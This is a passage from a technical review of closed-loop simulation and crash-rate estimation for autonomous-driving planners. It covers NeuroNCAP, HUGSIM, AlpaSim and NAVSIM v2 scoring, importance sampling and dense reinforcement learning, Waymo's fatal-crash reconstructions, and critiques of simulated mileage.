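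Zhou and colleagues reduced this distortion by forcing the blobs that make up the road to lie in nearly flat patches. In a test on four nuScenes sequences, this made the images slightly less accurate near the recorded path but more realistic away from it. Image quality along the recorded path is therefore a poor guide to how well a simulator will work when a planner leaves that path.

Even with this correction, Zhou and colleagues report poor images far from the recorded path and very close to objects. This is a problem for safety testing, because a planner that is about to crash is often both off the recorded path and close to an object.

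### NeuroNCAP, HUGSIM and AlpaSim

All three simulators draw new camera images after each movement of the ego vehicle, but they test different things.

| | NeuroNCAP | HUGSIM | AlpaSim challenge, main test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of scenes | 14 nuScenes sequences | More than 70 sequences from four public datasets | NVIDIA's own recordings |
| Other traffic | One car on a scripted collision course | Replayed, rule-driven or aggressive cars | Replayed |
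| Score | 0 to 5, for avoiding or softening a crash | 0 to 1, for safety, comfort and route completion | 0 to 1, for progress without a serious failure |

Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, modelled their scenarios on the European consumer tests for automatic collision avoidance. They removed the other moving vehicles and placed one car where the ego vehicle would hit it in about four seconds. That car was either stationary in the lane, approaching head-on or crossing from the side. They ran each scenario 100 times with small changes to the car's position, angle and speed. They generated the images with a neural radiance field, a network that learns the appearance of a scene from photographs. This method is slower than splatting. On the same graphics card, NeuRAD, the renderer behind NeuroNCAP, drew fewer than three images a second, while HUGSIM, which uses splatting,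 drew 89.

A planner that avoids the crash scores 5. Otherwise the score is:

4 × (1 − impact speed / impact speed with no reaction)

If doing nothing would lead to a crash at 10 metres per second and the planner brakes to 4 metres per second before impact, it scores 2.4. The score can't fall below 0.

The table below shows the results for UniAD and VAD with and without a final correction step, which pushes the planned path away from where the planner predicts obstacles. The braking rule uses UniAD's perception but not its plan. It keeps the car at constant speed and brakes for anything in front that the car would reach within two seconds.

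| Planner | Average score | Collisions, standing car | Collisions, oncoming car | Collisions, crossing car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, no correction | 0.73 | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| UniAD, with correction | 1.84 | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD, no correction | 0.66 | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| VAD, with correction | 2.75 | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Braking rule | 2.65 | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |

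Poor images can't explain most of these crashes. UniAD detected the inserted car 83% to 97% of the time at distances of 5 to 15 metres, depending on the scenario, and the braking rule used the same detections to avoid nine in ten standing cars. The planners detected the danger but drove on, probably because their training data contained nothing like it. The correction step sometimes made things worse by shifting the path towards the other car.

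The score and the collision rate can also rank planners differently. Against oncoming cars, the braking rule crashed every time but scored 1.80 because it hit them at lower speed. VAD with correction crashed less often but scored only 1.44. The later planner in *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) scored 2.38 in these scenarios. NeuroNCAP can expose a dangerous planner, but a good score is weak evidence of safety because the test uses only 14 source sequences, all chosen by hand. Ljungbergh and colleagues call the test necessary but not sufficient.

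HUGSIM covers longer stretches of driving, in more than 400 scenarios at four levels of difficulty. Easy scenarios have no moving traffic or only replayed traffic. Medium ones add cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model or drive at constant speed, and the two hardest levels add cars that try to hit the ego vehicle. An aggressive car generates many paths, predicts where the ego vehicle will go, and picks the path that comes closest to it without hitting anyone else. Some of these collisions may be unavoidable, so a low score at the top level doesn't always mean the planner made an error.

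The HD-Score resembles the PDM Score. At each moment, it multiplies the results for avoiding collisions and staying on the road by a weighted average of the results for time to collision and comfort. It then averages these values over the drive and multiplies that average by the share of the route completed. A planner that averages 0.8 over the drive but completes only half the route scores 0.4.

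In the original tests, UniAD's average score fell from 0.487 on easy scenarios to 0.143 on the hardest. Latent TransFuser, a camera-only version of TransFuser, fell from 0.528 to 0.081. Both did far worse on scenes from KITTI-360, a dataset with narrow streets, many parked cars and images unlike those in their training data. Neither scored above 0.08 there, even on easy scenarios. UniAD received only three of its usual six camera views on KITTI-360, but this is unlikely to be the main cause of its low scores, because it also received only three on the Waymo scenes and scored 0.664.

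Zhou and colleagues also noticed that planners kept predicting an open road when something blocked the way. Human drivers rarely end up facing a wall, so the training recordings contain few such views.

AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source simulator, draws on a much larger dataset, which NVIDIA says contains 1,727 hours of driving from 25 countries and more than 2,500 cities. Rubloff's *NVIDIA Unveils AlpaSim at CES* reports that the simulator's renderer uses a variant of Gaussian splatting. In the 2026 challenge, a drive scores 0 if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 metres or more from the route. Otherwise the score depends on how far the car gets compared with the human driver. Covering 80% of the human's distance earns the full score of 1, and covering 60% earns 0.75. Running a red light is not itself penalised.

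The challenge also has a separate set of nuPlan scenes. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim. E2E Closed Loop Challenge* lists as a known issue that, when scoring these scenes, the software had not been checking whether cars left the road. The organisers said they would rescore the existing entries.

### How an adapted openpilot scores on three simulators

The most useful recent comparison is *Lao Siji*, the November 2026 paper on openpilot. As shipped, openpilot keeps its lane and follows the car ahead, but it can't turn at junctions. Gao and colleagues kept openpilot's vision network fixed and retrained about 5% of its parameters, mostly on situations the planner reached while driving in AlpaSim. As in DAgger, a teacher with access to the map showed the planner how to steer back. The resulting planner came third in the AlpaSim challenge.

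The paper also reports tests of six other planners, including openpilot as shipped, on AlpaSim, HUGSIM and *Odyssey*, a benchmark of 100 longer routes through reconstructed streets.

| Planner | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.119 | 0.327 | 4.6 |
| AutoVLA | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 |
| WA-JEPA | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 |
| DrivoR | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 |
| openpilot, as shipped | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 |
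| py123d_garage | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 |
| openpilot, adapted | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 |

The AlpaSim column needs the most caution. None of its 433 test scenes were used for training, but Gao and colleagues used scores on them to choose the training method, the driving rules and the version they submitted, so 0.907 is probably somewhat too high. Third place in the challenge is more reliable evidence, because the organisers ranked entries on private scenes. On Odyssey, 68 of the 100 routes share recordings with the adapted planner's training data. The planner showed no clear advantage on those routes, but the uncertainty was too large to rule one out.

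The adapted openpilot planner scores 0.907 on AlpaSim, while WA-JEPA, which never trained in that simulator, scores 0.331. The two are level on HUGSIM, which played no part in training or selection. Part of openpilot's lead on AlpaSim therefore seems to come from familiarity with that simulator and its scoring. Training in reconstructed scenes still taught openpilot something that carried over to HUGSIM, where its score rose from 0.182 to 0.460.

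The learned planner's scores depend partly on a hand-written rule that limits its speed according to openpilot's estimate of the car ahead. Without that rule, at-fault front collisions on AlpaSim rose from 15 scenes to 76. With the rule, retraining on human recordings cut these collisions from 38 scenes to 15. Later training in AlpaSim improved the steering but did not reduce the collisions further. Left turns remained the weakest type of scene, with an average score of 0.72, compared with 0.96 for following a lane in town.

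### NAVSIM version 2: follow-up views prepared in advance

A closed-loop simulator has to generate each new image before the planner can take its next step. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced a compromise that became NAVSIM version 2. It generates a limited set of views beforehand and uses them to test whether a planner can continue from a position slightly different from the human driver's.

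In the first stage, as in version 1, the planner makes one four-second plan for a real recorded scene. The other vehicles now react, using the Intelligent Driver Model, but pedestrians still move as they did in the recording.

The second stage uses images that Cao and colleagues made in advance with Gaussian splatting. They placed starting points around the spot the human driver reached after four seconds. The points are half a metre apart sideways, up to two metres on either side, and five metres apart along the road. They gave each point a plausible heading and recent movement, taken from similar human drives. They removed points where the car would already be in a collision, off the road, on the wrong side of it or running a red light. The planner makes a new four-second plan from each remaining point, with about twelve per scene on average.

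Follow-up views near the end of the planner's own first plan count most. If a view starts a distance d from that end, its weight is:

w = exp(−5d²)

This is the benchmark's default setting. If three views start d = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 metres away, their weights are 0.82, 0.64 and 0.09. Planner scores of 90, 50 and 0 from those views then give a weighted average of 68. If the first plan scored 80, the combined score is 80% of 68, or about 55.

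The planner can therefore lose points for a bad position that its own first plan led to. But the closest view sometimes only roughly matches where that plan ends. If it starts two metres away and the next one starts three metres away, the closest view gets practically all the weight, even though the car would not really have been there.

### The extended PDM Score

Each plan, in either stage, receives an extended PDM Score (EPDMS):

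EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × LK + 2 × HC + 2 × EC) / 16

NC, DAC, EP and TTC have much the same meanings as in the original score. The other terms are new.

| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| DDC (driving direction compliance) | Distance driven against oncoming traffic | 1 below 2 metres, 0.5 from 2 to 6, otherwise 0 |
| TLC (traffic light compliance) | Whether the car obeys the lights | 1 or 0 |
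| LK (lane keeping) | Whether the car keeps to its lane | 1 or 0 |
| HC (history comfort) | Comfort, taking the car's earlier movement into account | 1 or 0 |
| EC (extended comfort) | Whether successive plans fit together smoothly | 1 or 0 |

The thresholds for driving direction come from the description in *FPD-Drive* (2026).

The score ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one in that scene. Suppose a planner passes the parked van by driving four metres in the oncoming lane. It makes 80% of the possible progress, fails the lane-keeping check and passes the rest. It would normally score 0.5 × (4 + 5 + 0 + 2 + 2)/16, or 41 out of 100. If the human also used the oncoming lane and left the centre of their own, both penalties disappear and the score is 94. This avoids penalising planners for sensible manoeuvres or labelling errors, but it also excuses real mistakes that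 the human made too, a risk Cao and colleagues acknowledge.

### What the 0.89 correlation covers

Cao and colleagues scored 83 planners on both the two-stage test and eight-second closed-loop runs in nuPlan. The two-stage scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the closed-loop scores, against 0.83 for a single-stage test. In a straight-line fit, the two-stage scores therefore account for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, and the single-stage scores for about 70%. The two-stage test needed 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 in nuPlan.

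The improvement is useful but modest, and it doesn't validate the reconstructed images, because all 83 planners were privileged and none of them used those images. nuPlan and NAVSIM version 2 also use the same kind of reactive car and similar scoring terms, which makes their scores more likely to agree. For this comparison, Cao and colleagues left out the scores for traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort, because nuPlan has no closed-loop equivalents.

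They checked the images separately with Latent TransFuser, which had trained only on real ones.

| Images | Accuracy in recognising roads, pavements and vehicles | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|
| Real, first stage | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Reconstructed, first stage | 37.6 | 61.0 |
| Reconstructed, second stage | 36.9 | 44.2 |

Replacing real images with reconstructions of the same views made recognition worse but hardly affected the plans. In the second stage, recognition accuracy barely changed further, yet the planning score fell by 17 points. Cao and colleagues conclude that the unfamiliar positions caused most of that fall, and the figures support this conclusion. But recognition accuracy is averaged over large areas, so a small distortion in a lane marking could mislead a planner without changing the average much.

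Planners still have much room to improve on NAVSIM version 2. Its public test has 450 recorded scenes and 5,462 follow-up views. In March 2026, the privileged planner PDM-Closed led with 56.6. DrivoR, which works from sensor data, scored 54.5, compared with 93.7 on version 1. The scenes are harder and the combined score multiplies two results, so the drop doesn't measure state drift alone. But DrivoR did have some trouble with the follow-up views. Its score for avoiding collisions fell from 99.1 in the first stage to 92.3 in the second, and its score for staying on the road fell from 98.2 to 91.6.

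Some papers report an extended score on the version 1 scenes without running the second stage, as with the adapted openpilot's 88.7. Cao and colleagues discourage this, and such scores aren't comparable with those on the leaderboard.

Reconstruction is the slowest step, taking one to two hours per scene before testing can begin. That is manageable for fewer than a thousand scenes, but slow for the millions of miles that a search for rare events may cover.

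### Generating scenes that nobody recorded

Reconstruction can move a car into the lane, but it can't easily turn a sunny afternoon into a snowstorm, and it can't show a street that no car has recorded. A generative world model learns from large amounts of driving video how scenes look and change. It produces new images one after another, which respond to the planner's actions if the model runs in a closed loop. Developers can also control the model with a layout of the road and traffic, as in DriveArena, an early closed-loop simulator of this kind.

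Both Waymo and NVIDIA have built world models for driving simulation. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle Simulation and Validation* describes a process that starts with reconstructed scenes and synthetic data. The company's Cosmos models then create variations in weather, lighting and rare events, and AlpaSim tests the planner on the results. In 2026 NVIDIA also showed AlpaDreams, a research preview that moves Cosmos towards closed-loop simulation (Rubloff, 2026, *Inside NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, NuRec, and AlpaDreams*).

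One objection to generated scenes is that the generator may invent things. A reconstruction is built from photographs, so its errors are mostly in places the cameras captured poorly, whereas a generator can get anything wrong, including how a pedestrian reacts or how far a car slides on ice. If its training videos show mostly dry roads, it might produce a convincing icy street on which cars stop as quickly as usual, and a planner that brakes too late would then pass. Zhou and colleagues point out that video generators can be inconsistent over time. This is a serious fault in a simulator, because a cyclist who vanishes for half a second doesn't test how a planner responds to a real one. They add that such models need a lot of computing power.

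A partial solution is to have the generator only draw the scene, while ordinary simulation software calculates the ego vehicle's movement and sets the positions of everyone else. The generator may then draw ice incorrectly, but it doesn't determine the braking distance. This works well for changes in weather and lighting but helps less with rare events, because somebody still has to decide how a frightened horse or a wrong-way driver would behave.

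Researchers could also use the check that Cao and colleagues ran on Latent TransFuser to test a generator. They would give a planner real images and generated versions of the same moments, and see whether its plans change. Matching plans on ordinary streets would be reassuring, but developers most need a generator for scenes such as floods and tornadoes, where there may be no real recording to compare with.

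## The case for estimating crash rates in simulation

A planner's PDM Score or Driving Score can't be converted into crashes per million miles, because NAVSIM and Bench2Drive concentrate on difficult situations and planners meet these far less often on ordinary roads. A regulator or insurer needs to know how often the car would crash in normal use, and how that rate compares with human drivers'. Some researchers estimate it in simulation, because measuring it on the road before release would take too long.

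### The rule of three

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, calculates how many miles a car must drive without a death to show that its death rate is below a given level. Suppose a car has the same small probability p of a death in every mile. The probability of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−np), which is about 5% when np is 3. A car with a rate of 3/n or higher therefore has at most a 5% chance of driving n miles without a death. If a car does drive n miles without a death, testers can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

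Human drivers' fatality rate is hard to match. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the federal road-safety agency NHTSA, puts the 2025 US rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives an estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, but the rate is usually lower in the first half of the year than in the second.

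Dividing 3 by the 2025 rate gives about 273 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock got 275 million from the 2013 rate of 1.09. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person dies during the test, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.74, and the requirement rises to about 431 million miles.

These distances are only enough to show that the car's rate is no higher than the human rate. Measuring the rate precisely, or showing that it is lower, takes much more driving.

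| Aim of the test, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than the human one, if no events occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

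A large fleet can drive far enough to estimate injury and crash rates, but only once it is on the road. Developers also keep changing the software, and miles driven by an old version may not count for the new one. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers need other methods in addition to road driving, including simulation and accelerated testing, and that some uncertainty would remain even with them.

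### A hundred million ordinary runs

Crashes are just as rare in a simulator that copies ordinary traffic. If each run has a probability p of ending in a crash, N runs produce about Np crashes. The standard error of that count, its typical random variation, is about √(Np). Dividing by Np gives the relative standard error:

relative standard error ≈ 1 / √(Np)

A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires about 100 crashes. If each run has a one-in-a-million chance of a crash, that takes about 100 million runs.

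With 15-second runs, as in nuPlan, this adds up to more than 47 years of simulated driving. A thousand computers running in real time could finish in about 17 days, which a large company could afford for a simulator that shows traffic as moving boxes. A camera-based simulator with ten decisions a second would have to render 15 billion sets of images, and do so again for the next software version.

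### Making danger common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by making dangerous behaviour more frequent in the simulator than on the road. Testers weight each run by its probability on the road divided by its probability in the simulator. To estimate the real crash rate, they add up the weights of the runs that ended in a crash and divide by the total number of runs.

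In an invented example, a car in the next lane either cuts in sharply or stays in its lane. On real roads, it cuts in once in 100,000 runs. The planner under test crashes in 10% of the cut-ins and never otherwise, so its true crash rate is one in a million runs. In the test, the car cuts in on half of the runs.

| | Cuts in | Stays in lane |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.00001 | 0.99999 |
| Probability in the test | 0.5 | 0.5 |
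| Weight | 0.00002 | 1.99998 |

In 2,000 runs, the test should produce about 1,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. The raw crash rate is 5%, which has no meaning outside the test. The weighted estimate is 100 × 0.00002 / 2,000, or one in a million, which is the correct rate. Its relative standard error is just under 10%, about the same as 100 million ordinary runs would give.

Now suppose that, in one run in a million, a ladder also falls off a lorry and the planner always hits it. The true crash rate doubles to two in a million. If the simulator never includes a falling ladder, the estimate stays at one in a million. More runs make the estimate look more precise but don't correct this error. The estimate can be unbiased only if every situation that can lead to a crash on the road has some chance of appearing in the test.

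A tiny chance satisfies this condition but has little practical use. If the ladder falls in one in 100 million test runs, a 2,000-run test has a 0.002% chance of including it. Nearly every such test would produce an estimate of half the true rate, with a small standard error. In a test that did include the ladder, that crash would have a weight of 100 and the estimated crash rate would be about 5%.

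In realistic traffic, each vehicle may choose a manoeuvre ten times a second, and the weight of a run is the product of the weights for all those choices. If 20 of the choices in a run are each twice as likely in the test as on the road, the weight of that run is about one millionth. When weights vary this much between runs, a few runs can dominate the estimate.

### Dense reinforcement learning

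In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues kept the weights under control by interfering with traffic only rarely. Every tenth of a second, each simulated car changes lanes or picks one of 31 levels of acceleration, with probabilities based on two large University of Michigan collections of human driving. The method estimates the chance of a crash within about a second and uses it to select the vehicle that poses the greatest threat and its most dangerous manoeuvre. A neural network then sets the probability of that manoeuvre, while all the other vehicles drive naturally.

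Ordinary reinforcement learning can't easily train this network because so few runs contain a crash to learn from. Feng and colleagues therefore deleted the moments when the surrounding cars' choices made no real difference to the chance of a crash, and joined the rest together. On a 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, this removed 99.78% of the simulation steps. They proved that deleting moments when those choices make no difference at all doesn't change the training signal on average and never makes it noisier.

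Each crash lowers the network's reward, and crashes with large weights lower it the most because they make the final estimate less stable. When the network also controlled the traffic during training, it could avoid this penalty by directing traffic away from crashes that were hard to estimate. As in the ladder example, a type of failure almost disappeared from the test, so the test underestimated the crash rate. The team fixed this by collecting the training data with a constant rule that made the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

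The table compares the runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence.

| Test | Runs in natural traffic | Runs in trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
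| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

To check for bias, the team also ran 234 million simulations of the two-lane highway in natural traffic. The weighted estimates agreed with these results for the types of crash, the speed differences at impact and the near misses. However, the natural runs had a crash rate of 0.158 per million, so they produced only about 37 crashes. That is enough to estimate the overall rate to within roughly 27%, but the rate for each type of crash is much less precise. The check rules out a large bias on this road but could miss a moderate one.

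The track tests used a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The car drove among virtual cars at two Michigan test sites. A simulator sent it their positions by radio, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds, and updated the virtual traffic as the real car moved. This tested real steering and braking without risking a real collision. It didn't test whether the car could detect other vehicles, because the car received their positions directly.

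The speed-up is also much larger on the track than in simulation, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Even after a thousandfold reduction, the highway test would have needed about 10,000 laps, more than a university team could manage. Feng and colleagues therefore replaced the traffic model with a simpler one, built from randomised versions of the Intelligent Driver Model and a lane-changing rule. The track results are crash rates in that simplified traffic, so they are weak evidence of crash rates on Michigan's roads.

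### Where the natural probabilities come from

Importance sampling corrects for the changes that testers make to the traffic, but not for errors in the traffic model itself. If the model has half as many cut-ins as real roads, the estimated rate of cut-in crashes will be half the true rate. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they covered mainly moving vehicles and road layout. They suggest extending the method to weather and other conditions, which would require large amounts of data on how often each one occurs. Those data may not exist for a fallen ladder or a flooded underpass.

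Researchers have since tried to set a standard for the traffic model. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, describe "statistical realism", a requirement introduced with the Neural NDE method. Simulated traffic must match real traffic in crash rate, crash types and severity, and near misses, as well as in everyday measures such as speed and following distance. This is stricter than the realism score in Waymo's simulated-agents challenge, which barely measures crashes. National records contain enough human crashes for this comparison, but they don't show how people behave around a self-driving car.

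*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to train test traffic that adapts to the vehicle under test. Adaptation matters because traffic trained to expose one planner's weaknesses may rarely produce the situations in which another fails. However, Feng and colleagues tested a second planner without retraining the traffic and still needed about a thousand times fewer runs. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) addresses the shortage of crashes in training with a risk field, a map of how dangerous each position around the car is. The map gives safety feedback at every moment instead of only after a crash. Sim2Val, a 2025 method, combines simulated results with a smaller number of real tests to make the estimate more precise.

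All of these methods still need a faithful simulator. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that a simulator that is easier than real driving creates false confidence.

### Searching for failures

Developers often want to find and fix a planner's weaknesses without estimating how often they matter. Adversarial scenario search finds these weaknesses by changing a scene until the planner fails. A simple version starts with a car cutting in 20 metres ahead of the planner's car and records how close the two come. It then varies the gap, speed and timing, keeps the changes that bring the cars closer together, and repeats until they collide.

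Feng and colleagues also used their training method for a search of this kind. The network controlled the eight nearest vehicles on a three-lane highway and received a reward of 20 for each crash and nothing otherwise. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, but the dense version learned to cause crashes. In one crash, the planner swerved to avoid a car cutting in and hit a car beside it. In another, three cars surrounded the planner's car and left it no room to escape.

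The swerve exposes a weakness that an engineer could fix. Three drivers would very rarely box in a car like that, and it isn't clear that any planner could escape. But the search rewards both crashes equally, so somebody has to judge which failures were avoidable, as with the aggressive cars in HUGSIM.

The number of failures found is also not a crash rate. It depends on how long the search runs, and a search that varies one gap by a few centimetres can count the same weakness hundreds of times. Suppose a search finds 400 crashes for planner A, all when three cars box it in, and 20 for planner B, all when a pedestrian steps out from behind a bus. If the boxing-in happens once in ten billion miles and the pedestrian steps out once in a million, and each planner always crashes in its own situation, planner B will crash 10,000 times as often as planner A.

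A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that there are none, since it may have covered the wrong scenes. Failures found by search are still useful for repairing and retraining planners. *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms* (2022) uses failure search this way, and *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) uses adversarial methods to make planners more robust in rare situations. A search can also support a rate estimate by finding types of failure that the test should include, but the estimate still requires knowing how often each type occurs on the road.

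### Waymo's reconstructions of fatal crashes

Crash records are a source of dangerous situations that really happen. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) tested Waymo's driving system in simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, where the company runs a robotaxi service. They started with all 107 fatal crashes there between 2008 and 2017. Public agencies supplied records for 92, and an outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of these without knowing who would use the results. The 92nd was unsuitable because the road had changed.

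Waymo then removed vehicles that its system couldn't reasonably replace, such as heavy lorries and motorcycles. It also removed cases on roads with a speed limit above 45 miles per hour, on motorway ramps, and in places that no longer matched its map. This left 72 crashes, 20 of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist, according to Claims Journal's *Alphabet’s Waymo Says Its Tech Would Avoid Fatal Human Crashes* (2021). The exclusions make sense for judging the service as it operated at the time, but the results don't apply to motorways.

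In each crash, the initiator is the road user who did something unexpected, such as running a red light, and the responder is the one who had to react. Waymo's system could replace the original vehicle in either role if that vehicle was suitable, which produced 91 simulations.

| Waymo's role | Simulations | Avoided without urgent action | Avoided by hard braking or swerving | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
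| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 20 | 12 | 7 |

Many of the original drivers were impaired, and software that obeys speed limits and traffic lights removes the cause of many crashes by design, so the perfect result for initiators is less impressive than it looks. The simulations do show that the system didn't create the same danger in another way. In three of the seven responder collisions, nothing the Waymo car did would have helped, because another vehicle hit it from behind.

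The simulator reproduced the noise and blind spots of the sensors. It also gave every software component a reaction time so slow that the real component exceeds it only 5% of the time. This put Waymo's driving system at a disadvantage, because the components would rarely all be that slow at once. However, Waymo owns both the driving system and the simulator, and Claims Journal noted that the study wasn't an independent assessment. The evidence available for reconstructing each crash also varied.

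### An attentive human in the same sixteen conflicts

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) compares Waymo's system with a model of a sober driver whose eyes are always on the danger, because beating a drunk or distracted driver isn't a demanding standard. Waymo calls this model NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", and it is more consistent than any real driver.

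The simulated driver's reaction time depends on how quickly the situation becomes surprising. Analysts mark when the first sign of danger appears and when the danger becomes clear, and a statistical model based on real crashes and near-crashes is used to calculate a single reaction time from that interval. The simulated driver then brakes at up to 8.3 metres per second squared, reaching full braking in about 0.3 seconds, or brakes and swerves to one side.

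The comparison covers the 16 responder cases in which Waymo's system had to brake or swerve urgently and wasn't hit from behind. Waymo's system avoided 12 collisions (75%) and the attentive driver avoided 10 (62.5%). Relative to the original crashes, Waymo's system reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the attentive driver.

A difference of two collisions could easily be chance. The injury estimates are somewhat stronger evidence, because Waymo had the lower risk in all six cases where the attentive driver crashed. In each case, a vehicle turned left across the car's path, and in three of them the simulated human had not begun to react before the impact. At 45 miles per hour, reacting half a second sooner gives a car 10 more metres to brake. But the analysts' judgement of when a danger begins also affects the reaction time, so marking that moment slightly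 earlier or later might change the outcome of a case or two.

The attentive driver also starts each conflict at the speed and position that Waymo's system had chosen. The comparison is therefore fair for emergency reactions, but it leaves out the driving that led up to them. A careful human might have slowed down earlier and avoided some of the 16 conflicts, or driven faster and got into others. In one case, the modelled driver did worse than the original driver because it started at Waymo's speed, which was at the speed limit and slightly faster than the original driver had been going.

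The paper suggests that outperforming such a model could help demonstrate a reduction in fatal and serious-injury crashes. Reconstructed human crashes aren't enough to support that conclusion, because all 72 cases are situations in which human drivers failed. They include no crashes that only an automated car would cause, such as by stopping suddenly for a harmless plastic bag. Scanlon and colleagues say that estimating the overall benefit requires knowing how often the system would encounter each kind of conflict. Without those frequencies, an avoidance rate of 82% in the responder crashes can't be converted into deaths per mile.

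Waymo (2023) later reported the contact events, including minor bumps, in its first million miles without a human driver. Those miles include problems that the reconstructions could not capture, but they are far too few to measure the death rate. Even after a million miles without a death, we could conclude only that the rate was below 300 per 100 million miles by the rule of three, a limit about 270 times the human average.

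## The case for road records and a written safety argument

A simulated crash rate reflects any errors in the traffic model and leaves out any danger the simulator doesn't include. Sceptics therefore place more trust in what cars have done on real roads. Regulators have also begun to ask developers for a written argument for why their evidence applies to the roads the cars will drive on next.

### Sifakis on simulated miles

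The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis, who won the Turing Award in 2007, is sceptical of simulated mileage. In *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* ("A Conversation with Turing Award Winner Sifakis"), an interview with 肖 (2026), he was asked about an American claim of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident, and he called such a claim technically meaningless. In his view, a simulated mile counts only if the developer relates it to real miles and states the weather, road conditions and vehicle configuration.

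His deeper objection concerns coverage, or how much of a system's possible behaviour the tests have exercised. Testers of ordinary software have established criteria for this. If a program has 40 points at which it can go one of two ways, it has 80 branches, and a tool can report that the tests ran 76 of them and list the other four. Nobody has a similar list of the situations a car can meet on a street, so even after ten billion simulated miles, testers can't calculate what share of all dangerous situations those miles contained. The falling ladder missing from the importance-sampling example is one such gap. Without a coverage criterion, Sifakis says, there is no scientific basis for asserting that a robotaxi is safe.

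Dividing the task into parts helps only partly. Sifakis puts the number of driving manoeuvres at about 15. Engineers can verify each one separately, but they must then verify the combinations, which is harder. Fifteen manoeuvres make 225 sequences of two and 3,375 sequences of three, not counting variations in the weather or the other road users.

Sifakis may be asking for something that nobody can supply for an open road. Even in ordinary software, running every branch doesn't prove a program correct, because a branch can work with one input and fail with another. He also advises Caocao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans to run 100,000 robotaxis by 2030, so he is not a disinterested critic. But his point about the billions of miles doesn't depend on a complete theory, because a developer could report the same total after repeating one empty stretch of motorway ten billion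 times.

### Koopman on new cities, new software and larger fleets

Road miles leave gaps in the evidence too. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has written about these gaps for years. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Koopman, 2025), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, he points out that every software update or change in the environment may invalidate earlier driving experience. Human crash rates also vary so much with circumstances that it is difficult to say what rate the car has to beat.

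Suppose a planner has driven 50 million miles in Phoenix with few crashes, and its developer then moves it to a city with trams and snow, which those miles didn't include. If engineers also retrain the planner before the move, it no longer makes the same decisions as the version that drove the Phoenix miles.

Larger fleets raise a different problem because they meet rare situations more often. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman expects a fleet of 1,000 cars to run into new and disorderly situations frequently, and warns that one-off events become continual incidents when a fleet grows tenfold. For example, a situation that one car meets once in a million days comes up about every 27 years in a fleet of 100, but every ten days in a fleet of 100,000.

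As a fleet grows, engineers have less time to fix a weakness before it appears again. Growth doesn't by itself raise the number of crashes per mile, as long as each car's failures are independent of the others'. But some events, such as floods and power cuts, affect many cars at once.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

The best public road record comes from Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

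| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
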